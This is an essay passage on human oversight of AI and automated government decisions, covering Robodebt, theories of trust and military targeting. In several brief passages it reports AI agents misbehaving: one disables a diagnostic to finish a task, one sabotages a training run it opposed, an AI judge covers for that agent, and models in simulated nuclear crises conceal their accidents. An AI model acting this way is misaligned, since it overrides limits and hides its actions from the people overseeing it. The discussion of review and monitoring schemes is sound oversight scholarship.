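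Engin and colleagues give three reasons for this requirement. Somebody has to bear responsibility for the decision. The chain of authorisation, which in a democracy runs from voters through parliament and ministers to officials, has to end with a human decision-maker. Somebody also has to be able to answer years later for consequences that nobody foresaw.

The core also has a second level, which covers patterns across many decisions. If a social network's software deletes millions of posts about a strike, it may narrow what a country can discuss, even though each deletion has little effect by itself and involves no fundamental right or irreversible harm. Similarly, a welfare system might treat one group worse in a way that shows up only when someone compares thousands of cases. Engin and colleagues want an institution to watch the whole pattern continuously and have the power to correct it,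 rather than a person to approve each deletion.

As they stand, the four criteria cover too much. A speeding fine is an exercise of coercive power, so a camera that issues fines automatically would be illegitimate even if every driver could easily contest the fine. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundary in each field to later work, and they might well exempt the camera. But a rule against delegating certain decisions is of little use until it specifies which ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) finds the same gap in industry, where it remains unclear which consequential decisions AI companies will reserve for humans. Anthropic, for example, is considering a requirement that people approve "certain decisions" in AI research but has not yet said which.

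### If people wrote the rules

Engin and colleagues answer three objections. One is that a system's decisions are already human decisions because humans design the rules it follows.

In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) develop a legal version of this thought. The US Congress may delegate power to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle", and courts have accepted principles as vague as acting in the public interest. A machine-learning system needs an objective function, a precise statement of the quantity it should maximise, so the officials who write one have given clearer instructions than Congress often does. Those officials can also reject the system's output or switch the system off. Coglianese and Lehr compare the system to the thermometer that food inspectors use to find the best temperature for storing fish.

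The thermometer is a fair comparison when the system only estimates something. But an objective function may also have to set how many cases of food poisoning are acceptable, which a thermometer does not do. Coglianese and Lehr also concede that at high speed officials may be unable to check outputs as they appear, and could only disable the system afterwards. That may be tolerable for a rule about fish, but it would be too late for the medical flight.

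Engin and colleagues reply that core decisions are the ones for which no rule written in advance is adequate. A rule might tell social workers to remove a child who is at serious risk of harm. The people who wrote the rule did not know that, in one family, a grandmother would move in and take charge. If a program takes her arrival into account and decides whether to remove the child, the people who wrote the rule have not made that decision.

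The reply is right about the grandmother, but it applies only to contextual moral judgment, which is one of the four criteria. A rule can completely settle whether a car was doing 70 in a 50 zone, even though the fine is coercive, so the objection stands for decisions of that kind. Even in the family's case, the reply shows only that someone or something other than the rule's authors must decide what the rule leaves open. It doesn't establish whether a machine may do so, which was the question in dispute.

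### Machines reviewing machines

The second objection is that another AI system could check the first and so restore the accountability that the core demands. Engin and colleagues answer that if system A reviews system B, the chain of authorisation gets longer without reaching a person. *The Non-Delegable Core* adds that hierarchies of AI monitoring AI obscure responsibility and make failure more likely.

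The reply succeeds against a chain of review that contains only machines. If the second system approves the removal of a child and the parents ask who decided, there is still nobody to name. But few people would propose such a chain. An AI reviewer could examine every case and send the doubtful ones to a person, and Engin and colleagues themselves want institutions in which machines flag the cases that need human judgment. So the reply shows that the last reviewer should not be a machine, but it doesn't settle how many of the earlier reviewers can be.

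Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in administrative law, which governs agencies that know more than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them. A judge who could not design a drug trial can still ask whether the drugs regulator stayed within its powers and followed its own procedures. People who cannot follow an AI system's reasoning might oversee it in the same way, using evidence from other systems.

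The value of a machine reviewer depends on what it checks against. Suppose a program calculates a man's debt from the wrong income figure. A second program that only repeats the arithmetic will confirm the debt every time, but one that gets his payslips from his employer will find the mistake. A clerk who only repeats the arithmetic will miss it too, so independent evidence matters more here than whether the reviewer is human.

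### Easier to question than an official

The third objection is that well-designed algorithms can be more consistent than the bureaucracies they replace, and easier to inspect and contest. Engin and colleagues consider this the strongest objection and cite Coglianese and Lehr among its sources.

A woman may suspect that a caseworker refused her a benefit because of her foreign surname. The caseworker denies it, perhaps sincerely. If a program had made the decision, an auditor could rerun her file with a different surname and see whether the answer changed, which nobody can do with a caseworker. But this test helps the auditor more than it helps her. Coglianese and Lehr accept that machine learning cannot by itself support causal claims, and argue that officials can instead justify a decision by showing that it serves a well-chosen objective. That may satisfy a court, but she wants to know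 what in her case led to the refusal.

Engin and colleagues concede all the advantages, but argue that consistency and inspection improve what the system does without settling who is accountable for it.

This is a correct reply to someone who thinks accountability means only a good audit trail, but Coglianese and Lehr do not have to think that. On their account, an official chose the objective, can override the result and may have to sign it, so there is already someone to hold to account. To answer this version, Engin and colleagues need to show that the official must take part in each decision, and here they mostly restate the requirement. They do say that authorisation is structurally a relationship between humans, but an official who authorises a program to decide ten thousand cases also has such a relationship with the minister above and the public below. So the reply does assume what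 it should prove, at least about whether the official must be present in each decision.

Defenders of human officials have another argument, which does not assume its conclusion. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, suggests that algorithms may prove to be "more faithful agents of democratic institutions" than people are. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) gives a reason to fear such faithfulness. Officials with different views contest decisions within government offices. A liberal state depends on their ability to resist from inside, whereas a perfectly faithful agent would carry out an unlawful order as efficiently as a lawful one.

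This argument depends on results, so evidence can count against it. If officials rarely resist, or resist mainly when they dislike a policy that voters chose, their ability to resist is worth less. *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) proposes that governments compare the human process with the digital one case by case to see which works better. That is a sensible way to choose software, but the comparison should include what happens under each process when leaders want something illegal.

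### Does someone have to be there each time?

Laid out in steps, the case for presence is this:

1. A decision in the core is legitimate only if some agent bears responsibility for it.
2. A machine cannot bear responsibility.
3. A person bears responsibility for a decision only by taking part in making it.
4. So a person must take part in every decision in the core.

The third step is doubtful, since ministers answer for their clerks' decisions, and Engin and colleagues accept that accountability worked this way before algorithms. Their treatment of patterns has a similar problem. If continuous monitoring is enough when software shapes what a whole country can discuss, it's hard to see why it could never be enough for a single welfare claim.

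Engin and colleagues could answer that a clerk beneath the minister always made the actual decision, and that the machine removes the clerk. Whether this answer works depends on what the clerk contributed. If the clerk noticed odd cases and got them right, then removing the clerk affects the quality of decisions, and they have said that their claim does not depend on quality.

A better answer, though not one they give, is that the claimant could talk to the clerk. A mother who may lose her child is owed a hearing with someone she might persuade, who has to look at her while deciding. This is a matter of fair procedure, and it would hold even if the hearing never changed an outcome. But it supports a weaker rule than having a person present at every decision. Under the weaker rule, a person would set the limits and answer for them, and anyone affected could reach a person with the power to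 change the result before serious harm was done. Most drivers caught by a speed camera will not want a hearing, and nothing seems wrong with fining them without one.

The two rules agree when harm is irreversible and there is no time to appeal. The people on the medical flight could not have asked for a hearing after the system fired, so both rules seem to require a person to decide on each shot. Yet over many nights, human crews would shoot down more medical flights than the system. Engin and colleagues recognise that declining to use a capable system can also fail the public, but they hold that a core decision cannot be delegated to a system, however capable it is. This suggests that no number of extra deaths would be enough to justify delegation, which would be difficult to defend to the passengers.

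### Robodebt

Engin and colleagues use Australia's Robodebt scheme to show what happens when human review disappears. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme held 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses and delivered a report of over 990 pages in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the report's overview, the source of most of the figures here.

Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on what they had earned in that fortnight. The welfare department also received annual income figures from the tax office. When these did not match the reported earnings, a compliance officer used to check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, require the employer to provide details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, picking those most likely to show an overpayment.

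Under Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015, a computer compared the figures, and recipients had to explain any difference online. If they did not, or if they only confirmed the annual total, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits for the other half and truthfully reported no income. The system would divide her A$13,000 by 26 and treat her as having earned A$500 a fortnight while on benefits. She would then receive a demand to repay some of the money, and might be charged a 10% penalty.

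The government planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. In September 2016 the scheme went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters to push people online, although only about 40% of recipients in the pilots had made contact. By late January 2017, 76% of those who had gone through the online system, or 99,404 people, had debts based on averaging. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

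CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports that the Royal Commission into Robodebt concluded that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did". The scheme's speed alone makes this plausible. At 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 43 years to get through the planned cases, so even mediocre human review would have kept most of the people affected from receiving a letter.

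But human involvement alone did not make a debt lawful. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff also relied on the tax office's figures to raise a debt when nobody replied, and the debts they raised under that unlawful rule were unlawful too. The old process protected people because officers had a duty to find out what someone had earned before demanding money. A program required to make the same check, with access to payslips, would have protected many of them as well.

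The machine also did only what its makers had foreseen. Lawyers in the social services department warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging. Members of the appeals tribunal set aside individual debts because averaging could not prove them, but the department corrected only those cases and carried on with the rest. Officials did resist from inside, as the argument from friction predicts, but other officials worked around them. The scheme lost its legal basis only in late 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised against it and a case reached the Federal Court.

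Robodebt also supports part of the case for algorithms, which is that an algorithm can be easier to inspect than an official, but only if somebody is allowed to inspect it. Robodebt's rule was so simple that a competent lawyer who read it could have seen what was wrong, but the debt notices gave no explanation. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission wanted agencies to make such rules available for independent experts to examine.

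Engin and colleagues say that it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. Even then, the consequences for individuals were modest. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, and referred nobody for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal court. Having many humans in the chain of authorisation did not make it easy to hold them to account.

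The case is an imperfect test of the institutional argument because the debts were wrong. If each one had been correct and lawful, the complaint that no person had looked at the file would have been far weaker. A more recent Australian dispute isolates the issue better. In October 2026 the country's Ombudsman criticised a tool that assesses older people for care. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), a human assessor uses the tool but cannot change its result, even if they judge it clinically inappropriate. The government expects to allow reviews in exceptional circumstances from January 2027.

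A private member's bill introduced in September 2026 would go further. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) reports that the bill would require human oversight and rights of review for automated decisions across federal services. It would also generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). This restriction is close to the fourth criterion of the non-delegable core, and it would not affect the speed camera.

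### What people will accept

Surveys and experiments measure perceived legitimacy, and people's reactions depend heavily on the task. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2018 American online experiment in which people judged algorithmic decisions about hiring and work evaluation less fair than human ones. They thought the algorithm lacked intuition and that being evaluated by a machine was dehumanising. In a survey covered by the same review, 56% of respondents found automated risk scores for parole unacceptable, and 57% said the same of automated screening of job applicants.

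Those two figures don't fit well with the idea of a non-delegable core. A parole decision determines whether the state keeps someone in prison, while a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere, yet people objected to both about equally. They seem to care less about coercive power than about whether a machine can understand a person. That concern is closer to the argument from performance, and it may fade if machines come to seem more perceptive.

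People tend to see decisions as more legitimate when humans and machines make them together than when machines make them alone. In an experiment by Starke and Lünich (2020) on how the European Union should set its budget, people rated an algorithm working with elected politicians about as highly as the politicians alone, for both the process and the results. They rated an algorithm deciding by itself lower.

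More recent work suggests that acceptance has several parts, which can move in opposite directions. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) gave 1,201 people in the UK short scenarios about AI in government, then measured their trust in government and their sense of losing control over its important decisions. Scenarios that stressed efficiency raised trust but made people feel less in control. One of the two trust questions was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", so a story about efficiency was likely to raise the score. The loss of control is the more interesting result, because people felt it even when the system was working well.

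*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of Finns about software that screens travellers for criminals and terrorists. It asked them to weigh security against privacy, given a certain number of innocent people whom the software would wrongly flag. Respondents who object to the screening itself can reject it whatever the number, but for everyone else the question makes legitimacy depend on results.

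None of these answers can establish moral legitimacy, and the preference for mixed arrangements is especially easy to exploit. Participants in such experiments read that a human takes part but cannot check whether the human does anything. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that formal authorisation by a person may not amount to a human decision, and proposes that companies disclose how they ensure that the people approving such decisions can judge for themselves. Official approval can also mislead. Officials misled Australia's Ombudsman, who reported in April 2017 that Robodebt's rules accurately captured the requirements of the law. Ministers and their departments cited that report against critics while the scheme kept raising unlawful debts for more than two years.

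## Trust: relying on a machine and trusting an institution

When officials misled Australia's Ombudsman about Robodebt, they betrayed the Ombudsman's trust. The computer that averaged people's incomes produced the unlawful debts, but it would be odd to say it betrayed anyone. Part of the case for human authority rests on this difference. If people can only rely on a machine, any trust they place in a mission must be trust in the people behind it.

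### What trust adds to reliance

Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), gives the example of Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their good will. It gives them a chance to harm you, and you are confident they won't take it. She writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust", and gives the example of a shop where somebody has poisoned the food. Customers who have no other shop may keep buying there, relying on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners.

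Trust probably doesn't require good will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, critics point out that people trust strangers without assuming they have good will, and that a confidence trickster relies on a victim's good will without trusting the victim. Some philosophers require a moral commitment or obligation instead. This fits pilots better, since passengers need the pilot to take seriously the duty to land them safely, but not to care about them personally.

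People who trust someone also usually leave them some discretion, within limits most people understand without being told. Baier says that a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if the intention was kind. DeBardeleben's simulation agent does something similar if it switches off a diagnostic to finish the job, which nobody had forbidden because any scientist would have known not to do it.

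### Deserving trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill separates trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which would justify it. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. The poll measured attitudes, which can be badly wrong. Professionals trusted Bernard Madoff with billions, and some parents distrusted a measles vaccine that was much safer than measles.

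O'Neill argues that systems of accountability can give people a reason to behave well and give outsiders evidence about who does. A system may do the first but not the second, for instance if only experts can follow its reports. She observes that polls generally showed trust falling over the same twenty or thirty years in which institutions tightened accountability. This casts doubt on the expectation that people will trust a mission as soon as an accountable human is in charge of it. The neighbours of an air base need evidence they can use, and a commander's name on a form gives them little.

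Engineers have a related idea, calibrated trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. An operator can trust a machine and still not use it, perhaps because there is no time to switch it on. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, rather than exceeding it (overtrust) or falling short of it (distrust).

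Trusting a machine too much or too little has bad consequences. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

A single overall level of trust is also too crude. Suppose the air-defence system is excellent at telling drones from airliners but poor at telling them from helicopters. A crew that trusts it moderately about everything will interfere when it is right about an airliner and accept its judgement too readily about a helicopter. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for how well trust distinguishes between a machine's different abilities. They also want trust to have good resolution, so that a large change in a machine's ability produces a large change in how far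 people trust it.

This definition does not require good will or a sense of obligation, so it is close to what Baier calls reliance. A perfectly calibrated crew would know how often the system shoots down the wrong aircraft, even if no one owed the passengers an explanation.

### Why trust might need people in charge

DeBardeleben observes that when people trust a professional, they are partly trusting the institutions around that person. A physician has a hospital, a profession and the law in the background, and a pilot has flight schools and accident investigators. An argument for human authority follows:

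1. To trust someone with your life, you need grounds for expecting them to meet their obligations.
2. With a surgeon or pilot you have never met, the grounds are mostly institutional. A profession trained them, an employer supervises them, and the law can investigate and remove them.
3. These institutions work partly because the surgeon or pilot has a standing to lose.
4. A machine has no standing to lose.
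5. So these institutions cannot give you the same grounds for trusting a machine.
6. They can give you grounds for trusting the people and organisations that answer for it.
7. So trust in the mission must attach to those people and organisations, and they need authority over the machine to deserve it.

The third step is a problem for the argument. A surgeon who is careful only for fear of losing a licence is like the poisoner deterred by guards. By Baier's standard, such a surgeon is relied on but not trusted. If institutions made people reliable only through fear, the machine would lack one source of reliability, and good training might supply another.

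The better defence uses the second job O'Neill describes, which is providing evidence. Teachers watch medical students for years, and a patient can infer from a surgeon's licence that nobody has found the surgeon careless or cruel. The power to remove bad surgeons keeps the licence informative. But regulators can also test a machine, certify it and withdraw the certificate after a failure. That would give people grounds for expecting the machine to work, though not for thinking that it recognised an obligation to them.

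So the conclusion needs to be weaker. Trusting an institution to use a machine well requires people with authority over whether the machine operates and on what terms, but it does not obviously require a person to make each decision. Airline passengers can trust the airline and the regulator to have chosen a good autopilot without anyone approving each movement of the controls. They would have much less reason for confidence if the airline could not switch the autopilot off, or if the regulator could not ground the fleet.

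### Separating the proposer from the approver

DeBardeleben defines trust as "willingness to delegate under uncertainty when the risk has been assessed and bounded". On this definition people can trust a machine, because trust depends on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a standard complaint that such theories do not distinguish trust from mere reliance. DeBardeleben could accept that, since he wants to know how much power to give an agent. He does warn that no arrangement of controls can make up for badly underestimating the risk.

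His main proposal is that the process that proposes an action should never be its only approver and auditor. For the failed simulation, it might work like this:

1. One model drafts a change, such as a looser numerical tolerance.
2. A critic sees the draft together with the diagnostic evidence, and asks whether the change alters the scientific meaning of the run.
3. A gate holds sensitive changes for additional approval.
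4. A separate component carries out approved changes in a restricted space, while a monitor watches.
5. Later, an auditor reads the whole record, looking for a series of small changes that together weakened the checks or widened the agent's powers.

The reviewer must differ enough from the proposer to notice what it missed. DeBardeleben describes simulated experiments by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed. An AI judge read the record and declined to report the agent because the judge shared its objection. Using models from different developers helps, but models that learned from similar text will share many faults. He thinks separation is strongest when the reviewer also has different information and powers.

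Calling this trust is odd because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, beyond some point, the more you monitor and constrain someone, the less you trust them. Trusting a software agent less seems to be no loss, but people then have to trust whoever oversees the reviews. Somebody has to choose the reviewers, notice when they have stopped disagreeing, and keep them even when they slow the work down. DeBardeleben's scheme doesn't need a human at every gate, since an independent system can give the approval, but it does need an institution that outsiders have reason to trust.

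### When a record is enough

People trust lifts because lifts nearly always work, not because they have thought about professions and licences, and passengers have begun to trust Waymo's driverless taxis the same way. If a good record is enough to justify that trust, perhaps it is also enough for an air-defence system, and the argument doesn't need to appeal to professions and licences.

A track record is enough to justify relying on a machine when the cases are frequent and similar and people can count the failures. If a machine has handled *n* independent, similar cases without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. So 3,000 runs without a failure support a rate below 1 in 1,000, while 30 support only a rate below 1 in 10. A lift's record of 3,000 safe journeys is therefore useful even to someone who doesn't know who would be held responsible if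 it fell.

The objection is therefore right about many machines. But passengers usually haven't seen the figures, and they copy one another. O'Neill mocks the idea that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. Somebody has to collect the record and publish it honestly, including the failures, and the manufacturer has a reason not to.

The rule also fails if the next case is unlike the earlier ones. An enemy who has studied the air-defence system will send whatever the system is worst at recognising, so its error rate on ordinary nights may be a poor guide to its error rate during an attack. A software update can also make the record unreliable, because the record comes from the old version. And if the simulation agent hides its mistakes well, the laboratory will count them as successes.

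Rare events are harder still. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Delegating Destruction* that a machine would have little real-world data on nuclear war to learn from. They recall that on the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely indicated an incoming American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, believed the warning was a computer error and did not report it up the chain of command.

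Defenders of human control like this story, but Petrov had no record either, because nobody had ever tested officers on real nuclear attacks. People could reasonably have believed that he knew what a nuclear war would mean and did not want one. That is a reason for confidence that doesn't depend on repeated trials, and a machine may not offer it. It is still a fairly weak reason, because another officer with the same wishes might have passed the warning on. Engineers can also test a machine on thousands of simulated warnings, which they cannot do with an officer.

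Neither a machine nor a person deserves much trust on a night like Petrov's. The best reason to have had him there, which is close to DeBardeleben's, is that he judged in a different way from the computer and was less likely to make the same mistake.

### What officers and the public trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed senior officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology, and rated their trust in the technology each time (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Features such as precision, autonomy and civilian deaths varied at random between scenarios. Brookings' *Trust but verify*, in which Lushenko appears to describe the same survey, reports a sample of nearly 100 officers and more than 800 ratings. The averages below are on a scale from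 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Human and machine share control | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Highest precision offered | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision offered | 0.59 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| US regulation | 0.66 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

The number of civilian deaths affected the officers' trust more than the degree of autonomy did. Moving from shared control to full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09, while moving from the fewest civilian deaths to the most lowered it by 0.31. The officers also trusted manually operated technology less than technology under shared control, so their trust did not simply rise with human control.

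Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, which Baier would call reliance. The officers also knew how many people each technology had killed before they rated it, so their ratings partly reflect the outcome. The result for regulation is better evidence for the institutional argument. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, even though the survey varied regulation independently of precision and casualties. The officers seem to have partly trusted whoever was overseeing the machine.

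One officer wrote that they wanted precision above 95% for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". This officer would accept better performance in place of accountability, which the institutional argument rules out.

Willingness to use a machine is a poor sign of trust in it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve the use of these technologies without trusting them. Kreps, George, Lushenko and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "trust paradox"*, proposed that the American public is similarly more willing to use AI than to trust it. According to Lushenko, regulation affected officers' trust, but the research with Kreps and colleagues found that it made no difference to public support.

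*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports the experiments closest to Baier's distinction. Three survey experiments on a representative sample of the US public varied how much of the work the machine did by itself. Greater autonomy had little effect on how reliable people thought a system was, but it lowered their interpersonal trust, so trust apparently depends on more than reliability. It also reduced the blame they put on a drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. That reduction is fair if the operator could not have prevented the deaths, but then the public needs to know who else should answer for them.

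Human control mattered less to respondents in other studies. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2015 American experiment in which 61% of respondents supported autonomous weapons that would protect US soldiers and work better than the alternatives. Support was 41% when the weapons were for attack and no more effective than the alternatives. The review also cites a 2024 Japanese survey by Arai and Matsumoto that found no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones. People's preference for a human decision-maker may therefore depend on their country and on what they think the weapon is for.

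*AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) relays the results of experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel were averse to targeting advice from an algorithm. Explanations reduced the aversion. This fits O'Neill's demand for usable evidence if the explanations helped the soldiers spot bad advice. If they only made all advice more persuasive, the soldiers came to trust the algorithm more without getting better at judging when to trust it.

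### Trust between enemies

Enemies also depend on one another. Baier notes that soldiers who put out a white flag trust the other side not to fire. In a crisis, governments have to judge whether an attack was deliberate. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) points out that this used to mostly involve humans trying to understand other humans. If an uncrewed ship opens fire, its owner may have ordered the attack, the software may have failed, or the ship may have followed its instructions in a situation nobody foresaw.

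An accidental attack can look deliberate if it happens during a crisis. Suppose a navy thinks there is a 1% chance in any month that a rival's uncrewed ship will fire on it by mistake. In quiet times, it puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 0.1%, so if the ship fires, the odds are ten to one that it was a mistake. In a crisis, the navy might put the chance of a deliberate attack at 10%, and the odds are then ten to one that it was deliberate. The rival's assurance that it was an accident would do little to change those odds, because a rival that had attacked deliberately would say the same.

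Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) explored this problem in 21 simulated nuclear crises, with AI models in place of governments. A random accident sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and this happened in 18 of the games. The affected model was informed that the action was unintended, but no model told its opponent, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression.

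Payne calls this an attribution error, which may be too harsh. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a discussion of the study on the LessWrong forum, points out that opponents saw only the action and had no sign that it was an accident. If accidents were rare, assuming intent could have been a sensible guess. It is more worrying that the models that had the accidents did not disclose them. Human governments might well do better, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that past military accidents raised tensions between states without leading to escalation.

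Wargames by Erik Lin-Greenberg suggest that machines can even calm a crisis when they are the target of an attack. The Forge's *Autonomous and automated weapon systems and traditional dynamics conflict escalation* summarises his finding that states retaliate less aggressively for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft, which makes sense because no crew is killed. The finding does not cover attacks by machines. When a machine kills sailors, their government has lost as many people as if a person had fired, and it has less idea why they were attacked.

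Schwartz and Horowitz come closest to testing whether a named human decider changes how people respond. They ran experiments on UK Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the study, some respondents read that Vladimir Putin would make the final decision to use the weapons, and others read that a computer would.

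All three experiments produced some evidence, which Schwartz and Horowitz call somewhat inconsistent, that the automated threat was more credible or made people more willing to back down. Their explanation is that a human leader has every reason not to start a nuclear war, while a computer will not take the consequences into account unless somebody has programmed it to. Respondents who read that Putin would decide could hope that he would change his mind. This hope weakens the threat, so an aggressive government has a reason to give up human control, even though human control makes everyone safer.

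After an accident, a human decider might help in a different way than with a threat. If an officer gave the order to fire, the other side can demand an explanation and see whether the officer faces a court. A government gives up more by punishing someone than by issuing a denial, so punishment is better evidence that it did not want the attack. If nobody gave the order, the government gives up almost nothing by blaming the software, so the other side has little reason to believe it.

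Governments could make such claims easier to check. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which states would share information about their use of military systems that learn. The navy in the example would benefit most from having seen how the rival's ships behave before one of them opened fire.

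## Human oversight in practice: when the responsible person has no real control

If a government puts an officer on trial after an accidental attack, the trial is good evidence of its intentions only if the officer could have prevented the attack. Otherwise the government has just found someone to blame. An institution can put a person's name on every decision a machine makes without giving that person control over any of them. This meets the institutional argument's requirement for an answerable human but achieves very little else.

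### What a reviewer needs

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander who receives a recommended target at 2:47 a.m. An ally supplied the AI model, and the commander has never met the intelligence staff who spent sixteen hours studying the target. The screen shows a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise.

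This commander has the right to say no, but real oversight requires more. A reviewer needs information that does not come from the machine, since a confidence score alone can't show whether it is wrong. The reviewer must know enough to interpret that information, including what kinds of mistakes the machine tends to make. The reviewer also needs enough time and must be able to refuse without penalty. If commanders have to justify refusals but not approvals, most will approve when in doubt.

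Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, had more than a score to base his judgment on. The system reported five missiles, and according to *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* (Malvisi, 2026), he reasoned that a real American first strike would involve hundreds or thousands. He had to break protocol to act on this, and his superiors later reprimanded him for not keeping his log properly. An institution that responds to a refusal with a reprimand should not count on its officers to refuse.

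The Cove suggests checks that a unit could try now. The operator would read out the score, the model and the source of its data, a second officer would have to agree to the riskier strikes, and the legal officer would work through five set questions. The first is whether the target is lawful on evidence the unit holds independently of the AI. This is the right question, but it only helps if the commander refuses the strike when the unit has no such evidence.

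Accounts differ on how much time reviewers get in practice. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli personnel spent about twenty seconds on each target recommended by a system called Lavender before approving it. The Israeli military acknowledged the system, described it as a database that helps human analysts, and called the magazine's figures baseless.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Someone may follow a bad recommendation or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. This is partly a sensible response to experience, though it can look like laziness. If a machine has been right 500 times in a row, checking its next output will probably waste effort.

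People who supervise a very reliable system for a long time also become less sensitive to abnormal signals, according to *Human-controllable AI* (2025). Telling them to concentrate is unlikely to help much, because people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out.

Overseers can also lose their skills. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes over routine work and leaves people to handle rare emergencies without the practice that would have prepared them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this to software agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer".

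*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports a possible example of this problem at four Polish centres, where doctors had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, when they worked without it, the figure was 22.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. If the AI caused it, then within a few months of getting the AI, these doctors had become worse at noticing what it misses.

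### The Patriot batteries

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, which the battery's computer classified as an anti-radar missile. The crew queried its identification transponder and got no response. A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they took to be self-defence. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of what else was in the sky.

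The second was a US Navy Hornet. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a battery picked up false signs of an incoming missile, and its crew brought the launchers to readiness. The crew had not decided to fire, but because the system was in automatic mode, readying the launchers triggered a launch.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the batteries operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. That makes sense for a barrage of missiles arriving faster than people can think. But in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 4,500, about half of its missile reports would be false. A crew could know that the system detected almost every missile and not know how often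 its reports were wrong.

These crews had the formal power to refuse, but they had little time, and almost everything they knew came from the machine they were supposed to check. The human crews at the invented air base may be in the same position. If so, their errors will not be independent of the system's.

### Tempe and the moral crumple zone

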